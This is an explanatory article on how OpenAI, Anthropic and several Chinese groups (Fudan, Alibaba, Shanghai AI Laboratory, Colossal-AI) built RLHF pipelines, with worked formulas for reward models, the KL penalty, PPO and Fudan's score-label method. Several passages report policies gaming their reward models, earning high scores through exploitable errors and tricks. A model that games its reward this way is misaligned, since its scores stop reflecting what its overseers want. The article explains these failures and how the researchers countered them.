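# How Chinese groups rebuilt reinforcement learning from human feedback after ChatGPT

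## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and what was public by 2022?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pre-trained model can continue almost any passage, but it has no tendency to help. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since web pages often do. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

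Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, then applied it to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used only 5,000 human comparisons to train a model to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers rewarded this, though it was not quite what anyone wanted, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

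When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it published no paper on how it had trained the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published eight months earlier, was the closest available description. It explains the three stages OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, to follow instructions. The Chinese groups used these stages as their starting point.

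### Demonstrations and the reward model

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. Training used about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors and the rest typed by customers into earlier OpenAI models. The model learns to predict the contractors' answers token by token, as in pre-training, but from a much smaller and better set of text.

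Imitation has limits, though, because good demonstrations are slow to write and show a model what to do without showing it what to avoid. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the rival AI company Anthropic, compared two ways of training models on pairs of good and bad answers. Models learned either to imitate the good answer or to score it above the bad one. Learning to rank did far better than imitation where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, and about equally well where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests.

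So the second stage replaces writing with judging. For each of 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model. It is a language model too, with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but in place of the final layer that produces word probabilities it has one that produces a single number, the score. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

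loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns a difference of scores into a probability. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would adjust the scores nearly three times as strongly. In its papers, Anthropic writes the same loss as log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)).

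Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding 100 to both would make no difference to training. OpenAI shifted all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs of answers together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

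When tested on contractors whose rankings it had never seen, the reward model predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the model predicted one contractor's preferences almost as well as another contractor would have.

### The penalty for drifting

In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the SFT model, which is now called the policy. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts in this stage. They needed no labels because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

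Using a reward model in place of human judgment is also the method's weak point, because a policy trained to raise its score will exploit the reward model's errors. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's second paper on the subject, showed this with an experiment. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two while tracking its score on the other. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. The two models could share errors, so the test probably misses some of the problem.

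The standard defence, which Ziegler and colleagues had already used in 2019, is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference, and the reward becomes:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give that answer. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. If an answer scores 2.0 and its log-probability ratio is 10, the policy is about 22,000 times more likely than the reference to produce it. With β at 0.02, InstructGPT's setting, the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 1.8. Raising β to 0.2 makes the penalty 2.0 and the reward zero.

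Ziegler and colleagues justified the penalty on the grounds that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful and keeps the answers varied. There was much less agreement on how large the penalty should be. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's value, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### PPO, the critic and four models in memory

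The algorithm that carries out the updates is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games, and described it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Generating fresh samples takes a lot of computation, so PPO was designed to take several training steps on each batch. Doing this naively often changes the policy so much at once that it ruins its performance.

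PPO looks at each action, which for a language model is each token. It compares the token's probability under the policy now with its probability when the policy generated the answer, and takes the ratio of the two. It also needs the advantage A, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than one would have expected at that point. PPO then maximises the average of:

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

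The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token was a good choice, with an advantage of 1, and training has already made it 1.5 times as likely as before. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, and the objective uses the smaller one. Raising the token's probability further would leave that value at 1.2, so the token no longer affects the policy update. If the advantage is −1 instead, the smaller term is the unclipped one, −1.5, and the clip has no effect. This is deliberate because it keeps the correction at full strength when the policy has made a bad token more likely.

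Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clipping limit, ε, set to 0.2, and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the results are good evidence that clipping helps small controllers but little evidence about language models with billions of parameters. OpenAI nonetheless kept ε at 0.2 for those models.

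The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but the clip compares it with the policy at the start of the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the SFT model, which never changes. A policy could stay within the clip's range at every step and still end up very far from the SFT model after a thousand batches.

That leaves the advantage. The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, perhaps hundreds of tokens long, and something has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. This is the job of the critic, a further model that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The building block is:

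δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before token t, V(s_(t+1)) is its prediction after it, r_t is any reward that arrives at that token, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which InstructGPT set to 1 (no discount). If the critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.9 after it, and no reward has arrived yet, the token earns a credit of 0.3. Most implementations then add the δ values of later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step, which is called generalized advantage estimation. Setting λ to 0 relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, which makes the credit inaccurate if the critic is wrong, while setting it to 1 relies on what actually happened in that one answer, which is noisy.

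*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai and ByteDance, points out that PPO on a language model therefore has to coordinate four models. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, the reference supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts the expected rewards used to calculate the advantage. Training updates only the policy and the critic, which need extra memory for their gradients. SFT, by comparison, needs only one model. For its largest InstructGPT model, OpenAI used a policy and a reference with 175 billion parameters each, but a reward model and a critic with only six billion each. It had found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable to train, and using them would also have greatly increased the computation needed for PPO.

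### What InstructGPT gained, and what it lost

OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation and SFT took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. More than 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, which limits what the results show about training models in Chinese.

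PPO made the models worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and at translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by also training the policy to predict ordinary pre-training text during each PPO update. They used eight times as many of these passages as reinforcement learning episodes and multiplied their effect by 27.8. They call this variant PPO-ptx, and it is what "InstructGPT" normally means. Raising the KL coefficient was simpler, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. PPO-ptx requires the original pre-training text, or something close to it, which a group building on somebody else's model may not have.

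This was the method as of 2022, and researchers have since changed or replaced parts of it. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three later techniques, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), that learn from human preferences without necessarily training a separate reward model. PPO is still a reference point for newer methods. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the clipped objective above and proposes removing the clipping.

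### What a group could read and download

The InstructGPT paper is more informative than its reputation suggests. Its appendix gives the learning rates, the batch size (512), the number of episodes (256,000), the clip range and the KL coefficient. PPO started from models trained for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pre-training data mixed in. These are separate from the SFT models described in the main text, which were trained for 16 passes, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI put samples of the models' output online with the paper.

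Anthropic published two papers and a dataset. Askell and colleagues set out the goal that many later groups adopted, an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They also reduced the need for human labels by first training the reward model on millions of ready-made comparisons from Stack Exchange votes, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism. Their paper covers prompting, imitation and preference models, the groundwork for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues then ran the reinforcement learning, using a recipe that differs from OpenAI's on almost every point where the two can be compared.

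| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | SFT on about 13,000 prompts | No demonstrations; training to behave as if a long HHH prompt were present |
| Human judgements | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons of two answers |
| Agreement | About 73% between contractors | About 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |
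| Reward model | 6 billion parameters | Up to 52 billion parameters |
| Prompts for PPO | 31,000, from customers | 137,000 from the comparison data, 369,000 written by a model |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Pre-training text mixed in | Yes | No |

Both recipes worked by their developers' own measures, which could reassure a newcomer, but neither paper shows which of the differences between them matter.

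Anthropic's comparisons were probably the most useful public resource, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues released the helpfulness data with their paper in April 2022 and promised the rest later. The dataset now known as HH-RLHF includes both. Early on, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, so it relies heavily on the preferences of a small group.

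For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply, so conversations got steadily worse. The data therefore shows a model what to avoid but almost nothing about how to handle a bad request well. Some of Anthropic's early policies learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues warned about this design and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead. Even so, models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone, according to *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper published in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

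Working code was scarcer. Ziegler and colleagues had released their code in 2019, along with some of their human labels, but the public version ran only on a 124-million-parameter model and only in the simpler setting where all the human data is collected in advance. OpenAI had also published comparisons of summaries from a 2020 project, which were useful for practice but very different from open conversation.

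### What was missing

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training recipe. It had also not released the human rankings behind InstructGPT, so outsiders could not retrain its reward model even if they knew every setting. Published settings also leave out many small programming decisions. Zheng and colleagues called the lack of open-source implementations a serious obstacle to work on RLHF and released their own code in response.

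Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made it clearer how many such decisions there are when they rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code and documented the details. The Chinese version of their account is *使用 PPO 算法进行 RLHF 的 N 步实现细节* (2023), roughly "N implementation details of RLHF with PPO". The old code rescales rewards and advantages within every small batch and starts the critic's output layer at zero. It clips the critic's updates as well as the policy's, and adjusts the KL coefficient during training to steer the KL divergence towards a target. It also divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before computing probabilities. When the engineers left that step out in an informal test, the policy drifted faster and performed worse. Even the optimiser, the standard routine that applies each update, works differently in TensorFlow, which OpenAI used, than in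 PyTorch, which is now more common.

Even running the original code was difficult. The engineers got it to work on only one configuration, eight Nvidia V100 processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and had to replace OpenAI datasets that were by then partly corrupted or lost. Their list appeared in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT and three months after Fudan's first study.

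## Which Chinese groups rebuilt RLHF in 2023, and how far did each get?

By the time the Hugging Face engineers published their list in October 2023, three Chinese groups had published their own PPO settings: Fudan University in July, and the companies Baichuan and Alibaba in September. Other developers had released chatbots by then but had either said little about RLHF or not used it. Fudan's chatbot, MOSS, was the first to reach the public, on 20 February 2023. Qian (2023) reported in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing* that heavy demand overloaded its servers. Baidu was still testing its rival chatbot internally at the time.

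The table grades each release by what its developers disclosed at the time. "Absent" means they did not use RLHF, and "announced" means they said they used it but gave too little detail to follow. "Documented" means they described their method closely enough for another team to attempt it, and "code" means they released programs that run it. Most of the dates before July 2023 come from Sun, Zhang and colleagues' timeline in *MOSS*, Fudan's 2024 paper on its chatbot.

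| Date | Release | RLHF | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2023 | MOSS, Fudan | Absent | A public chatbot; Fudan later used a cheaper substitute for PPO |
| 13 March 2023 | ChatGLM-6B, Zhipu and Tsinghua University | Announced | A model to download and one sentence about its training |
| 29 March 2023 | ColossalChat, Colossal-AI | Code | Scripts for all three stages |
| 7 June 2023 | InternLM, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Announced, with an outline | Three paragraphs on method, no PPO settings |
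| 15 June 2023 | Baichuan's first model | Absent | A pre-trained model only |
| July 2023 | Fudan's PPO study | Documented, with code | Experiments, training code and reward models |
| September 2023 | Baichuan 2 | Documented | Reward model and PPO settings |
| September 2023 | Qwen report, Alibaba | Documented | Settings, reward model accuracy and a human evaluation |
| January 2024 | Fudan's reward-model study | Documented | Methods for handling unreliable preference data |
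| March 2024 | InternLM2, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Documented | Full settings, and models from before and after RLHF |
| April 2024 | ChatGLM-RLHF, Zhipu | Documented | An account of the pipeline behind the ChatGLM service |

### Why an announcement counts for less

THUDM, the Tsinghua group that released ChatGLM-6B, wrote on the model's page that training had included SFT, "feedback bootstrap" and RLHF. That description leaves open who compared the answers, how many comparisons they made, which algorithm they used and whether the result was better than SFT alone. Zhipu's paper of April 2024 gives many such details, but it came 13 months later, and the pipeline it describes may not be the one used for the first model.

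Sun and colleagues, who were working on the same problem in China, compared the open models of the period and entered "Unknown" for ChatGLM's SFT data, reward model and alignment method. Zhipu, ChatGLM's developer, may still have had a good RLHF pipeline in March 2023. For Baichuan's first model, from June, they entered dashes, as they did for Meta's LLaMA, because both models had only been through pre-training.

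Their comparison also has flaws. It marks InternLM as unknown, although Shanghai AI Laboratory had published an outline. It also lists "PPO" beside Qwen's first release date, 11 April 2023, but Alibaba did not describe its PPO training until September. A reader skimming that row would credit Alibaba with RLHF five months before there was evidence for it.

Vague claims were common outside China too. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) graded 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT in June 2023. Most developers had announced their systems in blog posts, none had a peer-reviewed paper, and at best half had shared the data from the reinforcement learning step. After ChatGPT, any developer had a good commercial reason to claim that it used RLHF, and could do so without publishing evidence.

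*Baichuan 2* (2023) reports training details that other researchers can check, including the number of PPO iterations (350) and a KL coefficient that falls from 0.2 to 0.005. Fudan went further with its July study. According to OpenLMLab's release page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), the group released its code as well as reward models for Chinese and English, and the study later won the best paper award at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

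### ColossalChat

ColossalChat came from Colossal-AI, a software project for training large models cheaply. It counts only loosely as a Chinese effort, because Colossal-AI draws on the work of You Yang, a professor at the National University of Singapore, but it was bilingual and early. Synced's launch announcement, *ColossalChat*, calls it the first practical open-source project with a complete RLHF process. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, puts it among the first.

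The code trained LLaMA in the same three stages as InstructGPT. SFT used about 104,000 questions and answers in Chinese and English, which the developers built by collecting real questions from social media and having a language model write similar ones. The PPO script alternates between filling a buffer with scored answers and using them to update the policy and critic. It also adds a loss on ordinary text, as in PPO-ptx. The published dataset contains questions and answers but not the rankings needed to train a reward model.

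The code came without a well-trained RLHF model. The developers trained a model, Coati-7B, but their user guide, Colossal-AI's *ColossalChat*, calls it "just a baby model" that might get facts wrong and could not hold a conversation over several turns. They kept the online demo open for one week. It is unclear whether Coati-7B was trained with PPO. The launch announcement implies that it was, but in the guide's example commands, the SFT script saves a model of that name.

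In a later version of the guide, Colossal-AI compared Coati with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model that Stanford had trained further with SFT alone. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Coati's answer 41 times to 38 with the models in one order, and 45 to 33 with the order reversed. Swapping the order changed the margin from 3 to 12, and the two models had learned from different data, so the result is almost no evidence about whether PPO helped. The developers also thanked an outside engineer for advice on getting PPO to converge, which suggests they had trouble with it.

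ColossalChat offered a working example of how the parts fit together. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-Chat* (August 2023) still said that the field lacked an accessible and affordable pipeline for the whole process, though Microsoft was introducing a competing product.

### Alibaba's Qwen

Alibaba published the fullest account of RLHF from a large Chinese company in 2023. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) describes a reward model trained in two steps. The team trained it first on a very large set of comparisons, a step that Anthropic had introduced as preference model pre-training, and then on a set with better labels. To build the second set, the team sorted user prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for variety and difficulty. Qwen models of several sizes answered the prompts, annotators scored the answers, and the team formed comparison pairs from the scores.

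The second step helped mainly on Qwen's own answers. On answers from Qwen models not trained with RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 74.8%. On a test set that also included answers from RLHF-trained Qwen models, it rose from 61.6% to 69.7%. On Anthropic's basic helpfulness comparisons it fell from 76.5% to 74.0%, and on the four other public test sets it changed by less than one point. The five-point gap between the two Qwen test sets matters because PPO moves the policy towards answers like those from the RLHF-trained models, where the reward model is less reliable. Those answers may also be closer in quality, and so harder for anyone to rank.

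Before PPO began, the team froze the policy and trained only the critic for 50 steps, so the policy's first updates would not rely on an untrained critic. The policy then wrote two answers to each prompt, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Restricting the sampling reduced variety slightly, but rewards rose faster and ended higher. The team set the KL coefficient to 0.04, twice InstructGPT's, and clipped changes in the critic's predictions at 0.15. The learning rate was 1×10⁻⁶ for the policy and 5×10⁻⁶ for the critic.

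Alibaba also mixed in pre-training text, as OpenAI had, to limit the damage to other abilities. The team found that the KL penalty was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. The mixture worked only with far more pre-training text than PPO data. Too much weight on that text stopped the policy from learning to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, and too little had hardly any effect. The report doesn't give the right weight.

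Three annotators ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions covering knowledge, writing, code and mathematics. They preferred the 14-billion-parameter model with RLHF to the same-sized model with SFT alone, by what the team calls significant margins, but ranked it below GPT-4. This is better evidence than ColossalChat's because the two models differ mainly in whether they had RLHF. It is still one in-house test at one model size, and the team asked for a more rigorous assessment. Alibaba treated Qwen-Chat and Qwen-Chat-RLHF as separate models and named only Qwen-Chat in its release statement, so people who downloaded Qwen-Chat may never have used the RLHF version that did well in the test.

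### Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM

Shanghai AI Laboratory disclosed its method in two parts. *InternLM*, its 2023 report on a 104-billion-parameter model, outlines the three InstructGPT stages. The team used five million examples for SFT and trained a reward model to judge whether answers were helpful, harmless and honest. The prompts came from online conversations and from toxic requests written by the team. The only result the report states is that RLHF can help reduce toxic output, and it gives no figure for the reduction.

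The second instalment followed in March 2024 and is far more detailed. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, trained their reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs of answers. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and some developers train a separate reward model for each. InternLM2 used a single reward model with a different written instruction for each kind of task, so that it could judge a poem and a piece of code by different standards. The team also changed the loss:

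loss = −(1 − 2·max(0, P − ½))² · log P

P is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. If P is 0.4, the model prefers the response that the annotator rejected, so the first factor is 1 and the loss is the usual 0.92. If P is 0.9, the factor is 0.04, which reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.004. The model therefore learns mostly from hard pairs rather than those it already gets right. Another penalty kept all scores between −5 and 5, so that the team did not have to retune PPO for each new reward model.

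The group ran RLHF in three rounds. After each round, they looked for tricks the policy had found for earning high scores, and paired its early answers with its later ones. Training the reward model on between 20 and 100 such pairs was enough to largely stop it from rewarding a given trick. In a slower process, professional annotators compared answers from the SFT model and from various stages of PPO, which improved the reward model more generally.

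Many of the PPO settings match those Alibaba used for Qwen, including both learning rates, the 50 steps of training the critic alone and the 90% sampling rule. But Cai and colleagues did not clip the critic's updates, and they set the KL coefficient at 0.01, a quarter of Alibaba's. They also used about half as much pre-training text as PPO data, whereas Alibaba had thought a much larger volume of text essential. They still described their training as remarkably stable, and credited this partly to repeatedly repairing the reward model. If they are right, some settings that worried other groups may matter less when the reward model is good.

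The laboratory also released versions of its models from before and after RLHF. InternLM explains on the page for the 20-billion-parameter SFT version that the final chat model is the same model with online RLHF added. Outsiders could therefore measure what RLHF had changed, which Qwen's release did not clearly allow.

### What held the groups back

Human labels were expensive. Sun and colleagues wrote that Fudan, as a university, struggled to pay for them, and they used AI-generated data instead. Colossal-AI spent about $900 annotating its whole dataset. Liesenfeld and colleagues considered the lack of RLHF data a major bottleneck for small teams everywhere. InternLM2 used millions of comparisons, which most university groups could not afford, and a gap of this size is hard to close with clever methods.

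Computing power was a problem even before RLHF began. Pre-training MOSS took two months on 128 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly 185,000 processor-hours. Fudan chose 16 billion parameters partly so that it could fine-tune the model on a single machine with eight A100s. PPO needed much more computing power because it runs several models at once. InternLM2 used four models of the same size, so training the 20-billion-parameter version meant running about 80 billion parameters. Published settings did not transfer reliably, so a group could also expect to spend computing time on several failed runs.

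The third shortage was of open models that were good at Chinese. When Fudan started work on MOSS, Sun and colleagues found no Chinese model that was large and capable enough, so they took CodeGen, a code-writing model, and continued its pre-training on text that was only about 15% Chinese. Colossal-AI used LLaMA, which was pre-trained mainly on English, and acknowledged that later training could hardly make up for missing knowledge. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) reports that LLaMA averaged 32.8 on a test of Chinese instructions and the MOSS base model 28.5, while ChatGLM averaged 63.4. Part of ChatGLM's lead comes from the further training it had already received, but the MOSS version with SFT still scored only 44.5.

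This shortage eased quickly. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, scored 40.4. By September 2023 Alibaba had released a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters that scored 63.5.

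## Did Fudan's MOSS use reinforcement learning?

No, the MOSS model that Fudan released for download learned only by imitating example conversations. Fudan later described a better version, which was further trained to imitate answers labelled with a quality score. Sun and colleagues write that they built MOSS without human annotation or reinforcement learning algorithms. They ran PPO on it only as a comparison for their own method.

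OpenAI states that it trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT. EEPW's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS!全新插件系统,能上网,会鸡兔同笼(2)* (2023), a trade-press report on MOSS's open-source release, gives RLHF as one of the main differences between the two chatbots and says that MOSS instead learned by talking to people and other AI models. But MOSS learned mostly from conversations in which OpenAI's models had written both sides.

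People wrote many of the prompts behind MOSS's training data, so "without human annotation" means only that Fudan did not pay people to write good answers or choose between them.

### From OpenChat 001 to MOSS 003

Qiu Xipeng, a professor of computer science at Fudan, led the team, and his doctoral student Sun Tianxiang was a lead developer. By Sun's account, as EEPW reports it, the team had little computing power when ChatGPT came out and decided to start with the data. They copied user prompts from the appendix of an OpenAI paper and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, expand them into about 400,000 conversations. They then fine-tuned CodeGen, the 16-billion-parameter code-writing model, on these conversations. The team tested this version, OpenChat 001, internally in January 2023. It could follow instructions over several turns and understand Chinese, even though its training conversations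 contained no Chinese.

For MOSS 002, the version the public tried in February, the team wrote 188 seed prompts in Chinese and English. 130 asked for help with something, and 58 were meant to teach honesty, which Sun and colleagues define narrowly as knowing basic facts about oneself, such as one's name and developer. The team gave text-davinci-003 a few of the prompts at a time and had it write more like them. Because the new prompts tended to drift away from the originals, the team used only hand-written examples for the first 50 rounds and later added some of the model's output.

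This produced about 1.12 million prompts. The team also needed requests likely to draw harmful responses from a model. Text-davinci-003 tended not to write these, so the team took 38,873 from a public Anthropic collection, bringing the total to the 1.2 million that the paper reports.

Text-davinci-003 then wrote the conversations, playing both the user and MOSS. Its instructions described MOSS as a polite assistant, born in Shanghai on 7 February 2023, that usually replies in 50 to 300 words and often lists practical suggestions. The team described the answers it wanted and relied on OpenAI's model to produce them, rather than learning from people's choices what a good answer looks like.

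After removing duplicates and very short entries, the team had about 100,000 real prompts from the public trial. Just over half were open questions and 13.5% concerned code. Users could also mark answers with "like" or "dislike", but Sun and colleagues describe using only the prompts. According to EEPW, the team found that Chinese users' requests were quite different from those of the customers in OpenAI's paper. It therefore chose about 10,000 of the new prompts as seeds and generated 1.1 million conversations for MOSS 003, this time with gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI had just made available to developers.

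Sun and colleagues say this data has the same distribution as real users' requests, but by their own figures, role-playing made up 5% of users' prompts and 23% of the training conversations. Some of the mismatch was probably deliberate, since the team chose seeds for difficulty as well as frequency.

Sun also denied that MOSS was distilled from ChatGPT, meaning trained to copy its answers, pointing out that gpt-3.5-turbo did not exist when the team finished MOSS 002. That is a fair defence of the February version, although that version had also learned from an OpenAI model. The defence does not apply to MOSS 003, which learned directly from gpt-3.5-turbo.

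### How good was the imitation?

The team tested the new SFT model, MOSS-SFT, on 1,200 user prompts held out of training. The paper refers only to "automatic evaluations" and does not name the judge.

| MOSS-SFT against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier SFT model, trained on synthetic prompts | 71.20% | 12.12% | 16.68% |
| Chinese Alpaca, 13 billion parameters | 68.47% | 13.31% | 18.22% |
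| gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.86% | 31.89% | 41.25% |

MOSS-SFT therefore matched or beat gpt-3.5-turbo on 59% of the prompts, which is impressive for a 16-billion-parameter model from a university. But gpt-3.5-turbo had generated the conversations MOSS-SFT was trained on. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's tone and layout more easily than its knowledge, and an automatic judge may give higher scores for that style. These results also predate the preference training, so they don't show whether it helped.

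SFT also accounted for much of MOSS's honesty and harmlessness. On RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model continues a text offensively, MOSS-SFT had a lower toxicity score than the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it beat the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca, although MOSS's base model had started well behind Alpaca's. MOSS-SFT was weaker on knowledge, and the team conceded that its score on MMLU, a broad exam, was not competitive.

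Further SFT taught a separate version to use a search engine, a calculator and an equation solver. When the search engine was available, this version called it for 99.3% of the test queries written for it. The figure for the equation solver was only 52.3%.

### A preference model trained on GPT-4's choices

Plain SFT treats every example as equally worth copying. According to Fudan University's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023), Sun said soon after the launch that MOSS gave both good and bad answers, especially in Chinese, and that the team hoped to "raise the lower limit". To do that, the team needed a way to tell good answers from bad ones without paying people to judge them.

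In early tests, the team sampled several answers from MOSS and had a stronger model rank them, but even models such as gpt-3.5-turbo had difficulty distinguishing the answers. To make the differences larger, the team generated another 113,000 conversations and collected six versions of the last reply in each. Four came from older OpenAI models of increasing size (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001), one from gpt-3.5-turbo and one from MOSS-SFT. GPT-4 then chose the better reply in each of the 15 possible pairs per conversation, which gave about 1.7 million comparisons.

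The team built its preference model (the paper's name for a reward model) from MOSS-SFT and trained it for one pass over the data, in the same way as InstructGPT's. It agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of validation pairs. InstructGPT's reward model agreed with new contractors' rankings 69.6% of the time, and Qwen's scored below 75% on answers from Qwen models.

The comparison favours MOSS. Sun and colleagues attribute the 96.6% to the large differences in quality between the six models. An answer from text-ada-001 will nearly always lose to one from gpt-3.5-turbo, so a preference model could score well by recognising which model wrote each answer. GPT-4 is also a single judge, and its judgements are probably more consistent than those of 40 contractors.

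The preference model was used on a harder task than the one it was tested on. In the next stage it scored replies from the SFT data, all written by gpt-3.5-turbo, and in the PPO comparison it scored only answers from MOSS. In both cases it had to separate good and bad answers from a single model, which the team had already found difficult. The paper doesn't report accuracy for such answers, and I expect it to be far below 96.6%.

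### Asking for a score of 100

Sun and colleagues call their substitute for PPO preference-aware training (PAT). It has four steps:

1. Take 100,000 conversations from the SFT data and score the last reply in each with the preference model.
2. Sort the conversations into six groups by score, and label the groups 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.
3. Put each reply's label in front of it and fine-tune MOSS-SFT on the result for two passes.
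4. When someone uses the model, insert the label 100 before every reply.

In the paper's example, a user asks what MOSS can do. The reply lists its abilities and is labelled 60. During training, the model reads the label first and then learns to predict the reply, so it learns what kind of reply gets a 60. Even a poor reply is useful, because the model can learn from it what a poor reply looks like. The idea comes from reinforcement learning research, where hindsight experience replay treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it achieved. The training is still ordinary next-token prediction.

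Bayes' rule shows what the label can do at best:

π(y | x, label 100) ∝ π(y | x) · P(label 100 | x, y)

The left side is the probability of answer y to prompt x when the software sets the label to 100. It is proportional to the answer's frequency in the data multiplied by the chance that such an answer earned the top label. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last two belong in the top group. With the label set to 100, a perfectly trained model would give those two answers probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and the others zero. This method picks out the best answers already in the data. PPO can move beyond the data towards any answer that scores higher, which gives it more room to improve but also to exploit the preference model's mistakes.

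The labels have another weakness. The preference model learned only from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so nothing in its training made scores comparable between prompts. PAT nevertheless sorts replies to 100,000 different conversations on one scale. If replies to brainstorming requests tend to score higher than replies about code, a label of 100 will partly reflect the type of request. The paper does not mention any correction for this.

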